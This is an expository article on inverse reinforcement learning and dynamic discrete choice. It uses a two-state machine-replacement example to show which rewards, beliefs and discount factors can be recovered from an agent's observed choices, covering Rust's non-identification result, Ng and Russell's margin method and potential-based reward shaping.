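# Recovering Reward, Transition Beliefs and Discounting from Choices in a Markov Decision Process

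## The decision model, the record and the question

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each period an agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a payoff and moves, partly by chance, to the next state. Engineers and economists mostly start with the payoffs, the transition probabilities and the agent's patience, and compute the best way to behave. In the inverse problem, an observer watches the agent for as long as she likes and tries to infer its payoffs, its beliefs about the transition probabilities and its patience.

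Two fields study this problem. Econometricians call their version dynamic discrete choice (DDC) and use it mainly to predict how people would respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had hardly varied, so economists had to infer car owners' preferences before they could forecast the effect of cutting it. Machine learning researchers call their version inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and usually want a machine to pursue a human demonstrator's goals. One group has inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Reward in IRL is the same thing as per-period utility in economics.

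The economic work dates from the mid-1980s. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, list four seminal papers, on fertility, occupational choice, patent renewal and machine replacement. The last is John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), which used ten years of monthly records from the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, to infer the costs its maintenance superintendent, Harold Zurcher, had in mind when he decided which engines to replace. In a footnote, Rust already called this an "inverse" problem. In a later handbook chapter, *Structural estimation of Markov decision processes* (1994), he proved that the problem has no unique answer without further assumptions. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much the choices leave undetermined.

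Stuart Russell sketched the machine-learning version in a short abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ng and Russell (2000) supplied the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They met the same obstacle, which they call degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. The two literatures developed separately and came together only after Brian Ziebart and colleagues gave IRL a probabilistic form with formulas almost the same as Rust's. Sanghvi, Usami, Sharma and colleagues (2021) later showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning With Explicit Policy Estimates* that the main estimation methods of both fields solve the same class of optimisation problems.

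### States, actions and the value of a plan

A workshop has one machine, which is either good or worn. Each period, the operator keeps it or replaces it. This is Zurcher's problem reduced to two states, small enough to solve by hand.

In general the model has a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$, and three further objects describe the agent. Together they are the primitives:

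- The reward $r(s,a)$ is the payoff of one period in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- The transition law $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that the agent attaches to finding itself in state $s'$ next period after taking $a$ in $s$. Nothing earlier than the current state and action matters, which is what "Markov" means.
- The discount factor $\beta$, at least 0 and below 1, is the weight the agent puts on a reward that arrives one period later. Two periods' delay brings the weight down to $\beta^2$, and so on.

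Keeping the machine earns 1.799 if it is good and 0.825 if it is worn. Replacing it earns 0 in either state. If the operator keeps a good machine, it will be worn next period with probability 1/2. A worn machine stays worn if kept, and replacing a machine provides a good one next period. The discount factor is 0.9. The operator's beliefs match how machines actually wear, but an observer cannot know that in advance, nor can she know that replacing earns exactly 0.

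A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards discounted:

$$V_\pi(s)=E_\pi\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\beta\,r(s_1,a_1)+\beta^2 r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\,\big|\,s_0=s\,\big].$$

The agent wants the policy with the highest value in every state, and the value function $V(s)$ records that highest value. To find it the agent needn't compare whole futures. The best action today is the one that maximises today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads, on the understanding that the agent will go on choosing well once it gets there. This is the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman:

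$$V(s)=\max_{a}\left[r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')\right].$$

The expression in brackets is called $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking $a$ now and choosing optimally afterwards. Although $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, there is exactly one solution. If we put two different guesses for $V into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most $\beta$ times as much as the guesses did. Since $\beta < 1$, repeated substitution converges to that solution from any starting guess.

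### What an endless record contains

If the observer records states and actions forever, then for every state that recurs infinitely often, the share of visits in which the agent takes action $a$ converges to the choice probability $\pi(a|s)$. The observer can also count where each action led, which gives her the true transition probabilities for actions the agent keeps taking. She learns nothing about where an untried action would have led. Magnac and Thesmar point out that an agent who learns only from experience also has no evidence about the consequences of actions it never takes.

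The log doesn't record the agent's rewards, discount factor or beliefs about transitions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) treats the absence of rewards as what makes the problem an inverse one. Some economic data do include what Aguirregabiria and Mira call payoff variables, such as a worker's earnings, which carry information about reward, but the pure problem has no such variables. The observer does see transitions, such as how machines wear, but the operator acts on beliefs about wear that may differ from them. Most applied work assumes rational expectations, meaning that the believed transition law equals the true one. Magnac and Thesmar adopt this assumption under the name of perfect expectations and call it quite a strong one.

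### Why choices look random

Under the Bellman equation as it stands, each state has one best action, barring ties. With the rewards above, the operator would keep every good machine and replace every worn one. Real records are less consistent. Rust's simplest model implied that Zurcher should replace an engine when its mileage passed a fixed threshold, but the mileage at replacement in the data ranged from 82,400 to 387,300, which no single threshold can produce.

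The usual statistical fix is to add an error term to the decision rule. Rust rejected this as inconsistent with the theory, because an agent who is assumed to optimise would then depart from the optimum at random. He assumed instead that the agent optimises perfectly but knows things the observer doesn't. For example, a mechanic may hear a noise, or the shop may have a spare engine. The model represents such things as shocks $\varepsilon(a)$, one for each action, so the full reward for taking $a$ in $s$ is $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. The agent sees all the shocks before choosing.

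Three assumptions make this tractable. The shocks add to the reward and don't interact with it. Fresh shocks arrive every period, independent of the old ones, and they influence the next state only through the action the agent picks. And each shock follows the type 1 extreme value distribution, also known as the Gumbel distribution, with mean zero and scale $\sigma$:

$$\Pr(\varepsilon\le x)=\exp\left(-e^{-(x/\sigma+\gamma)}\right),\qquad \gamma\approx0.577.$$

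All three assumptions are restrictive. Under the first, the operator's private information can make keeping the machine more attractive today, but it can't make wear matter more. The second excludes an operator who privately knows that this particular machine is unreliable, because that knowledge would persist into next month. Rust admitted that independence was a strong assumption and tested it. The third serves mostly to simplify the algebra.

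It comes out as follows. The agent picks the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. The probability that all of these sums lie below some number $x$ is a product of Gumbel probabilities, and multiplying them out gives

$$\prod_a \exp\left(-e^{-((x-Q(s,a))/\sigma+\gamma)}\right)=\exp\left(-e^{-(x/\sigma+\gamma)}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the original shock distribution again, moved up by $\sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$. The original had mean zero, so this shift is the expected value of the best option. Write $V(s)$ for the value of being in state $s$ before the shocks arrive, and the Bellman equation becomes

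$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\sigma}\right),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s').$$

Machine learning researchers call this the "soft" Bellman equation because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum. The smoothed maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most $\sigma\log|A|$ and approaches it as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. The solution is unique by the same substitution argument as before.

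The choice probabilities need only one more step. Raise $Q(s,a)$ by a tiny amount, and the agent gains on exactly those occasions when it would have chosen $a$ anyway. The derivative of $V(s)$ with respect to $Q(s,a)$ is therefore the probability of choosing $a$:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}.$$

This is called the logit formula in economics and the softmax in machine learning. Taking logarithms gives $\sigma\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The observer can estimate the choice probabilities on the left by counting choices, but she can't see the values on the right. Doubling both $\sigma$ and every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so we can set $\sigma=1$ without loss of generality and measure reward in units of the shock scale.

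### The machine solved

With $\sigma=1$ the operator's problem comes down to two equations in two unknowns:

$$V(\text{good})=\log\left(e^{1.799+0.45V(\text{good})+0.45V(\text{worn})}+e^{0.9V(\text{good})}\right),$$

$$V(\text{worn})=\log\left(e^{0.825+0.9V(\text{worn})}+e^{0.9V(\text{good})}\right).$$

If both values start at zero, the first round of substitution gives 1.95 for a good machine and 1.19 for a worn one, and the second gives 3.42 and 2.52. After about seventy rounds, the values are within 0.01 of their limits, 16.09 and 15.18. The difference between them converges much faster, reaching 0.915 by the third round against a limit of 0.916. The operator's choices depend on this difference, not on the overall level.

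| State | Action | Reward | Next state | $Q(s,a)$ | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | 1.799 | good or worn, 1/2 each | 15.87 | 0.8 |
| good | replace | 0 | good | 14.48 | 0.2 |
| worn | keep | 0.825 | worn | 14.48 | 0.5 |
| worn | replace | 0 | good | 14.48 | 0.5 |

The operator replaces 20% of good machines and 50% of worn ones. The logarithmic form of the logit formula provides a quick check on the arithmetic. Replacing earns 0 and leads to a good machine, so $\log0.2=0.9V(\text{good})-V(\text{good})$, and hence $V(\text{good})=10\times1.609$.

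Under this policy the machine is good in five periods out of nine, and the operator replaces it in a third of all periods. Both states keep recurring, and the operator keeps taking both actions in each, so the observer eventually learns everything this kind of record can show. Without the shocks, the two values would be 12.41 and 11.17. The shocks average zero, but they raise the values substantially over a long future because the operator sees them before choosing and can take them into account.

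### The same formulas from a taste for randomness

Machine learners usually reach these equations by another road. In maximum-entropy IRL the agent receives no hidden shocks. It earns a bonus for being unpredictable, and maximises

$$E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\sigma H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right],\qquad H(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s).$$

The entropy $H$ is zero for an agent that always takes the same action in state $s$, and largest for one that chooses every action with equal probability. In state $s$, the agent chooses probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_aQ(s,a)+\sigma H(q)$. At the optimum, $Q(s,a)-\sigma\log q_a$ is the same for every action, so $q_a$ is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$. This is the logit formula, and substituting it into the objective gives the soft Bellman equation.

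Kang states the equivalence as a theorem. If the shocks are mean-zero extreme-value and the entropy weight equals the shock scale, then for a given reward, transition law and discount factor, both models give the same $Q$, the same policy and the same probability for each possible record. So no record, however long, can show whether an agent is responding to hidden circumstances or likes to randomise.

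The two stories lead to the same equations but differ a lot as psychology. On the economists' reading, the entropy term is the average shock that comes with the chosen action, which is 0.50 per period when the machine is good and 0.69 when it is worn. When an operator replaces a good machine, the shock in favour of replacing averages 1.61. Rawat and Rust find it hard to see why a person should care about entropy for its own sake, and they seem right about bus engine replacement. But the entropy story may be literally true of a robot whose designers put the entropy bonus into its training.

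### The question, and a count of unknowns

With the form of the shocks held fixed, the model defines a map $f$ from the primitives to behaviour, $\pi=f(r,p,\beta)$. The inverse problem is to determine whether $f$ has an inverse, that is, whether a given $\pi$ comes from only one combination of reward, transition law and discount factor.

The first two definitions below follow Magnac and Thesmar. Two sets of primitives are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for everything the observer can record. A model is identified if no two different sets of primitives are observationally equivalent. A single quantity is identified if it takes the same value in every set of primitives consistent with the record, and partially identified if the record narrows it down to a set of values.

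Suppose a second operator cares nothing for the future, so that $\beta=0$, and earns 1.386 for keeping a good machine and 0 for everything else. By the logit formula, this operator also replaces with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, and the machines wear as they did before. The two operators are therefore observationally equivalent, although only the first plans ahead. For both operators, the $Q$ of keeping a good machine exceeds the $Q$ of replacing it by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.386. With $\sigma=1$, this difference is the same for anyone who replaces good machines one time in five, so the choices identify the difference in $Q$ but not the reward behind it.

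More data would not solve this problem. Rust (2003), in *Inverse Problems and Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Structural Models*, contrasts it with ordinary statistics, where a growing random sample eventually reveals the unknown distribution the statistician wants to learn. More observed choices give better estimates of the choice probabilities, but many different sets of primitives may produce the same probabilities.

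Counting gives a first idea of how many. There are $|S||A|$ rewards. For each state and action the agent holds $|S|$ transition probabilities that sum to one, which makes $|S||A|(|S|-1)$ free numbers. The discount factor adds one more, and the total is $|S|^2|A|+1$ unknowns. Against these the observer has $|S|(|A|-1)$ free choice probabilities. With ten states and three actions that means 301 unknowns and 20 equations. (Rawat and Rust describe the situation as "more equations than unknowns", which is the wrong way round.)

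The machine example has nine unknowns: four rewards, the operator's beliefs about four transition probabilities, and the discount factor. The observer has two free choice probabilities, 0.2 and 0.5. She has also measured the four true transition probabilities, but she can use them as the operator's beliefs only if she assumes rational expectations. Even then, she has six numbers for nine unknowns.

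This count suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, because the equations are nonlinear. Having as many equations as unknowns wouldn't guarantee a unique solution, and the 1.386 above shows that some quantities can be recovered when there are fewer equations than unknowns. Even if the observer assumes rational expectations and knows the discount factor, she has only two choice probabilities from which to recover four rewards. In general she is short by $|S||A|-|S|(|A|-1)=|S|$ equations, one for each state. Observing an agent with more actions doesn't help, since each extra action adds one choice probability and one unknown reward per state.

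## What choices reveal when the agent never varies

Without shocks, the workshop's operator keeps every good machine and replaces every worn one. The probabilities of keeping a good and a worn machine, 0.8 and 0.5 with shocks, become 1 and 0, so the log contains only one action per state. The observer can no longer tell whether the operator slightly or strongly prefers to replace a worn machine. She also can't see what replacing a good machine or keeping a worn one would lead to, because the operator never does either.

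### Any rule is optimal for some reward

Write $\delta(s)$ for the action the agent takes in state $s$, and let $\delta$ be any rule at all, however odd. Now give the agent a reward for following it:

$$r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\delta(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\delta$ collects 1 in every period, which is worth $1+\beta+\beta^2+\cdots=1/(1-\beta)$. No policy can do better, because no period pays more than 1. An agent that departs from the rule once loses 1 today and can't make it up later, since every state it might land in is worth the same $1/(1-\beta)$:

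$$Q(s,\delta(s))=1+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta},\qquad Q(s,a)=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\ \text{ for any other } a.$$

So $\delta$ is the only optimal rule. The argument holds for any transition law and for every $\beta$ from 0 up to 1, so we can't learn anything about the agent's beliefs or patience from a fixed rule alone.

A constant reward restricts behavior even less. If every action yields $c$ in every state, then every policy is worth $c/(1-\beta)$, so every rule is optimal, including random and time-dependent ones. The reward above, by contrast, makes $\delta$ the only optimal rule.

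It may look like cheating to describe what someone does and then call the description a motive. But ordinary motives can differ just as much. Here are three operators, all with the discount factor of 0.9 and correct beliefs about how machines wear:

| Operator | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn | $V(\text{good})$ | $V(\text{worn})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | 1.799 | 0 | 0.825 | 0 | 12.41 | 11.17 |
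| Rule-follower | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Scrap dealer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.10 | 3.79 |

The producer, the scrap dealer and the rule-follower always keep good machines and replace worn ones, but they differ in which machines they would rather have. The producer has the rewards we started with and makes money by running machines, so it prefers a good one. The scrap dealer earns a commission on each worn machine traded in, so it prefers a worn one and keeps good machines only so that they will wear out. The rule-follower has no preference.

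### Rust's theorem, Ledyard's theorem and what they leave to test

This is the core of the theorem in section 3.5 of Rust's 1994 handbook chapter. Rust explains in a note to students in *Econ 560a Assignment 1* that essentially any decision rule is optimal for an expected-utility maximiser with some utility function and some beliefs. Magnac and Thesmar point out that the proof in the chapter sets the shocks to zero, so it doesn't apply to their model.

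Rust has since described the result more broadly. In the slides of his 2003 talk, he credits the same chapter with a version for extreme-value shocks, in which a potential changes the reward but not the choice probabilities. In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, Rust (2014) says that he and Magnac and Thesmar proved non-identification even under rational expectations and the other standard assumptions. The broader claim is true, but the argument above isn't enough to prove it, because with shocks a reward has to reproduce the exact probability of each action, not just rank the right action highest.

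Game theorists had already met a similar problem. In a Bayesian game, each player has some private information and picks a strategy, which assigns an action to each piece of information the player might have. The strategies form a Bayes equilibrium if each is a best reply to the others, given the players' beliefs. Ledyard (1986), in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, concluded that "almost anything" could be such an equilibrium, provided that the players' prior beliefs give every possibility some weight and no player uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Under these conditions, an analyst can always find an increasing function of each player's utility that makes the observed strategies an equilibrium. An increasing function preserves the ranking of outcomes and changes only the player's attitude to risk.

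Rust regards the single-agent result as a special case of Ledyard's, though the two don't quite match. Ledyard's analyst can still tell that a player who uses a dominated strategy isn't optimizing, whereas an observer who may choose the reward freely can explain any choices as optimal.

So an observer has to know something about the reward beforehand to refute the claim that an agent optimises. Zambrano's *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* shows that the predictions of expected-utility maximisation depend critically on what the analyst knows about the decision the agent faces. For example, Rust and Sungjin Cho studied another replacement problem, at a car rental company. Their model took profit as the reward and implied that the company was replacing its cars too early. The company tested this in a controlled experiment, and profits rose by more than the model had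 predicted. The executives said they found the experiment compelling, but the company didn't change its policy.

If the reward is profit, the company was not optimising. But Rust suggests that it replaced early because a conglomerate had just bought it, and the executives worried about having to justify an older fleet to their new superiors. If we add that worry to the reward, early replacement may be optimal. Rust says that a theory with enough freedom to explain everything "actually explains nothing", and that economists have become so good at justifying decisions in this way that it's unclear what would count as a bad one.

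The econometricians James Heckman and Salvador Navarro complained that the non-identification results had made the DDC project look empty, with its findings dependent on whichever formulas the investigator picks. Rust replies that admitting the problem doesn't make estimation meaningless. Economists usually restrict the reward to a formula with a few parameters, and a restricted model can fail to fit the data. This answers the worry about testing, but it doesn't help much with the scrap dealer, because a formula that leaves out commissions may fit the log perfectly.

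### The rewards that fit, as a set of inequalities

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, describes every reward that makes a given policy optimal. Suppose the observer knows $\beta$ and the transition law. The log contains no transitions for actions the agent never takes, so she must have learned those probabilities from another source, such as an engineer's manual.

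Let $r_\delta$ be the list of rewards for the actions taken, one per state, and let $P_\delta$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the rule. The value of following the rule forever satisfies $V_\delta=r_\delta+\beta P_\delta V_\delta$, so

$$V_\delta=(I-\beta P_\delta)^{-1}r_\delta.$$

The rule is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain by departing from it once and then returning to it:

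$$V_\delta(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V_\delta(s')\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

If one of these inequalities fails, the agent gains from that departure, so the rule isn't optimal. If they all hold, $V_\delta$ is the only solution to the Bellman equation, so no policy of any kind does better.

Since $V_\delta$ is linear in the rewards, so are the inequalities, and there is one for each action not taken in each state. Ng and Russell's best-known version lets the reward depend on the state alone. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it in a few lines: today's reward $R(s)$ is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels from both sides. If $\beta$ is above zero, this leaves

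$$(P_\delta-P_a)(I-\beta P_\delta)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every action } a,$$

where $P_a$ is the transition matrix for an agent that always takes $a$.

For the workshop, let keeping a good machine earn $x$ and replacing a worn one earn $y$. The general inequalities work out as

$$r(\text{good},\text{replace})\le\frac{20x+9y}{29},\qquad r(\text{worn},\text{keep})\le\frac{18x+11y}{29}.$$

The rewards for the actions the operator takes, $x$ and $y$, can be any two numbers. The log only gives an upper bound on the rewards for the actions the operator never takes. For the producer, the upper bound on the reward for keeping a worn machine is 1.117. The true reward is 0.825, but the log would be the same if it were zero or minus a million.

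Most of the observer's information about how much is at stake comes from the operator's apparent lapses, which the shocks cause. Even with the shocks, she was two equations short of recovering the four rewards. Without them she has only two inequalities, and all four rewards can vary at once without violating either.

If the reward can depend only on the state, the only rewards that fit the log in this example are constants. Replacing always gives the operator a good machine next period, while keeping a good machine does so only half the time. An operator who cares only about which machine is in the workshop should therefore replace in both states if they prefer a good machine, and keep in both if they prefer a worn one. The log shows neither pattern, so the operator must be indifferent. The restriction rules out the true explanation, which is that running a machine earns money and replacing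 it doesn't.

### Choosing one reward by its margin

Constants always satisfy the inequalities, so Ng and Russell needed some way to avoid useless answers. They look for the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from its rivals. For each state they take the gap between the $Q$ of the chosen action and the $Q$ of the next best, and they maximise the sum of these gaps:

$$\sum_s\Big[Q(s,\delta(s))-\max_{a\ne\delta(s)}Q(s,a)\Big].$$

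They have to cap the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles every gap. They can also subtract a penalty for large rewards, which favours simpler answers. The result is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly.

We can try this on the producer's log. If rewards depend only on the state, every admissible reward is constant and every gap is zero, so the margin gives no reason to prefer one to another. If rewards may also depend on the action and must lie between −1 and 1, then the sum of the gaps is

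$$\frac{38x+20y}{29}-r(\text{good},\text{replace})-r(\text{worn},\text{keep}).$$

Without a penalty, the margin is largest when the reward is 1 for both actions the operator takes and −1 for both of the others. This is the rule-follower's reward again, on a different scale, and the margin rule returns it even when the operator who produced the log wants to make money.

Nothing in the log is evidence for a wide margin. The producer's gaps are 1.24 for a good machine and 0.29 for a worn one, and real agents often face close decisions. Ng and Russell call their criteria heuristics, and *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the Indian Institute of Science, notes that different studies have used different secondary objectives to suit their applications. How much this matters depends on the purpose, and Ng and Russell had two in mind: teaching a machine a skill and finding out what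 a natural system is optimising. A robot that only has to copy the producer in the same workshop could use any reward that makes the producer's rule the only optimal one, but a biologist learns nothing about an animal's goals from the margin.

### The unit and the zero point of reward

Some of this ambiguity would remain even if the observer could watch the operator in every conceivable workshop. Replace $r$ by $ar+b$, with $a$ greater than 0. For any policy $\pi$ and any starting state,

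$$E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\beta^t\big(a\,r(s_t,a_t)+b\big)\right]=a\,V_\pi(s)+b\,(1+\beta+\beta^2+\cdots)=a\,V_\pi(s)+\frac{b}{1-\beta}.$$

The same increasing function transforms every policy's value, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If we double the producer's rewards and add 5, the value of a good machine rises from 12.41 to 74.81 and that of a worn one from 11.17 to 72.33, but the operator makes the same choices. The proof doesn't depend on the particular transition law, so changing how machines wear wouldn't help us tell the two sets of rewards apart.

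Economists know this ambiguity from the expected-utility theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy a few consistency axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. They also proved that two utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other.

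To connect this with rewards, think of a policy as a lottery over histories, where the utility of a history is its discounted sum of rewards. Suppose that $r$ and $r'$, with the same $\beta$, rank all lotteries over all conceivable histories in the same way. By the uniqueness clause, there are numbers $a>0$ and $c$ such that, for every history,

$$\sum_t\beta^t r'(s_t,a_t)=a\sum_t\beta^t r(s_t,a_t)+c.$$

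Subtracting the equations for two histories that differ only in their first period shows that $r'(s,a)-a\,r(s,a)$ is the same number $b$ for every state and action, so $r'=ar+b$.

An observer who could ask the operator to compare any two lotteries would learn the reward up to its unit and zero point. The log shows only which of the policies available in this workshop the operator likes best, so it can't separate the producer from the scrap dealer, even though their rewards are not affine transformations of each other.

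With shocks, the observer fixes the unit of reward by setting $\sigma=1$, so $a$ is no longer free. Multiplying $r$ alone then changes the choice probabilities. For the operator who doesn't care about the future, doubling the 1.386 earned by keeping a good machine raises the probability of keeping it from 0.8 to 0.94.

The analyst still can't compare two people without a further assumption. An operator who keeps 94% of good machines may care more about output than one who keeps 80%, or may have fewer private reasons to act otherwise. Rawat and Rust note that the choice probabilities go to 0 or 1 as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero. Once the choices stop varying, they no longer provide a unit for measuring reward.

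### When the agent can stop

Adding $b$ is harmless only if the agent collects it for the same length of time under every policy. Suppose the operator can also close the workshop for good, and that a closed workshop is worth zero. A policy that closes it after $T$ periods gains

$$b\,E[1+\beta+\cdots+\beta^{T-1}]=b\,\frac{1-E[\beta^T]}{1-\beta}$$

from the change, where $T$ may depend on chance. A positive $b$ favours policies that stay open longer, and a negative $b$ favours closing early.

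With the original rewards, the producer never closes, because even a worn machine is worth 11.17. If the producer must pay a rent of 1.2 per period, so that $b=-1.2$, the best plan is to run the good machine until it wears out and then close. A good machine is then worth $0.599/0.55=1.09$. Replacing a worn one would cost 1.2 today and bring in a good machine worth $0.9\times1.09=0.98$ in today's terms, a net loss of 0.22. At a rent of 2, every action that keeps the workshop open loses money, so the producer closes immediately.

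The rent changes the ranking because it stops when the operator closes. If the operator owed it forever, closed or not, the end state would be worth $b/(1-\beta)$ instead of zero, and the old ranking would return. Multiplying by $a$ doesn't change the ranking in either case, since $a$ times zero is zero.

Rust considers a firm that can leave its market permanently for a scrap value that the observer knows. If the observer also knows the scale of the shocks, she can infer the differences in $Q$ from the firm's choices. She can then use the value of leaving to find the level of every $Q$.

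## The rewards that fit the same choice probabilities

Once we put the shocks back, the observer can tell the producer from the rule-follower if her log is long enough. She couldn't do so without the shocks. The rule-follower earns 1 for keeping a good machine or replacing a worn one and 0 otherwise. With shocks of scale 1, the rule-follower replaces 27% of good machines and 73% of worn ones, while the producer replaces 20% of good machines and 50% of worn ones.

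However, many other rewards also give choice probabilities of exactly 20% and 50%, and we can describe all of them. Suppose the observer knows the discount factor, the operator's beliefs about transitions and the distribution of the shocks, so only the reward is unknown.

### From choice probabilities to differences in Q

In any state, $\sigma\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Subtract this equation for one action from the same equation for another, and $V(s)$ drops out:

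$$\log\pi(a|s)-\log\pi(a'|s)=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')}{\sigma}.$$

The $Q$ for keeping the machine is 1.386 higher than the $Q$ for replacing it when the machine is good, and the two are equal when it is worn. If we added 100 to both $Q$s in a state, the operator's choice probabilities would not change. We can therefore recover the differences in $Q$ within each state from the choices, but not the level.

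This doesn't depend on the Gumbel distribution. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller proved in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993) that the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences in $Q$ for any known shock distribution whose density is positive everywhere. With two actions it's easy to see why. The operator keeps the machine whenever the shock to replacing exceeds the shock to keeping by less than $Q(s,\text{keep})-Q(s,\text{replace})$. If $F$ is the distribution function of that gap between the shocks, then

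$$\pi(\text{keep}|s)=F\big(Q(s,\text{keep})-Q(s,\text{replace})\big).$$

Since $F$ is strictly increasing, we can invert it to recover the difference from the probability. With more actions, each probability depends on several differences and the proof is harder, but the conclusion is the same. Economists call this the Hotz–Miller inversion and use it to estimate rewards without solving the Bellman equation again for each candidate reward.

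### Adding a potential

Take any function $h(s)$ of the state, which we'll call a potential, and change the reward to

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+h(s)-\beta E[h(s')|s,a].$$

The agent's choices stay the same. To prove this, guess that the new value function is $V+h$ and substitute it into the definition of $Q$:

$$Q_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+h(s)-\beta E[h(s')|s,a]+\beta E[V(s')+h(s')|s,a]=Q(s,a)+h(s).$$

The two terms in $E[h(s')]$ cancel. Every action in state $s$ has gained the same amount $h(s)$, so the expected value of the best option also rises by $h(s)$, which confirms the guess. The Bellman equation has only one solution, so that solution is $V+h$. The differences in $Q$ between actions haven't changed, so the choice probabilities haven't either. None of these steps depends on the shape of the shock distribution.

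We can also add up the changes over time. Along any history of states the agent receives, on average, an extra

$$h(s_0)-\beta h(s_1)+\beta\big[h(s_1)-\beta h(s_2)\big]+\cdots=h(s_0).$$

Whatever the agent gains by entering a state was already deducted from its reward in the period before. Only $h(s_0)$ is left over, and the agent can't change the state it starts in.

Now give the workshop a potential of 0 for a good machine and 1 for a worn one. The operator receives an extra 1 in every period that begins with a worn machine, and pays 0.9 times the probability that the next period will begin with one:

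- Keeping a good machine earns $1.799+0-0.9\times\tfrac12=1.349$.
- Replacing a good machine earns $0+0-0=0$.
- Keeping a worn machine earns $0.825+1-0.9=0.925$.
- Replacing a worn machine earns $0+1-0=1$.

The value of a good machine stays at 16.09, and the value of a worn one rises from 15.18 to 16.18. With a good machine, keeping has a $Q$ of $1.349+0.45\times(16.09+16.18)=15.87$ and replacing has a $Q$ of $0.9\times16.09=14.48$. The gap is still 1.386, so the operator replaces with probability 0.2. With a worn machine, both actions have a $Q$ of 15.48, so the operator replaces with probability 0.5.

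The altered reward gives a different explanation for those choices. Under the original reward, keeping a worn machine earns 0.825 more in the current period than replacing it, but the operator hesitates because replacing it brings in a better machine. Under the altered reward, replacing it earns 0.075 more in the current period, but the operator hesitates because a worn machine is now slightly more valuable to have.

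In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied the same family of rewards for reward shaping, the common practice of giving a learning machine extra rewards to speed up its training. They wanted extra rewards that wouldn't change which behaviour was optimal, and wrote them as $\beta\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, so their $\Phi$ is our $-h$. Rawat and Rust use their sign convention, while Rust's 2003 slides and Kang use the one above.

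### Why no other reward fits

Suppose two rewards $r$ and $r'$ lead to the same choice probabilities, with the same discount factor, transition law and shocks. By the Hotz–Miller inversion they have the same differences in $Q$, so within each state $Q'(s,a)-Q(s,a)$ is the same for every action. Call this common difference $h(s)$. The expected value of the best option must differ by $h(s)$ as well, so $V'-V=h$. Since the reward is whatever remains of $Q$ after we subtract the discounted future,

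$$r'(s,a)-r(s,a)=\big(Q'-\beta E[V']\big)-\big(Q-\beta E[V]\big)=h(s)-\beta E[h(s')|s,a].$$

So $r'$ is $r_h$, and every reward that fits comes from a potential. Rust's slides derive this class in much the same way. Kang states both directions as one theorem and credits the converse to Magnac and Thesmar and to a 2021 paper by Haoyang Cao and colleagues.

Different potentials always give different rewards. If two of them gave the same reward, their difference $d$ would satisfy $d(s)=\beta E[d(s')|s,a]$ in every state. The largest absolute value of $d$ would then be at most $\beta$ times itself, which is possible only if $d$ is zero. The class therefore has exactly $|S|$ free dimensions, which matches the number of missing equations in our earlier count of unknowns.

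For the workshop there are two. If $g$ is the potential of a good machine and $w$ that of a worn one, the rewards that fit are

$$\begin{aligned}r_h(\text{good},\text{keep})&=1.799+0.55g-0.45w, & r_h(\text{good},\text{replace})&=0.1g,\\ r_h(\text{worn},\text{keep})&=0.825+0.1w, & r_h(\text{worn},\text{replace})&=w-0.9g.\end{aligned}$$

When $g=w$, the potential adds $0.1g$ to all four rewards, which only shifts their zero point. The gap between $g$ and $w$ matters much more because it changes how strongly the operator prefers one machine to the other.

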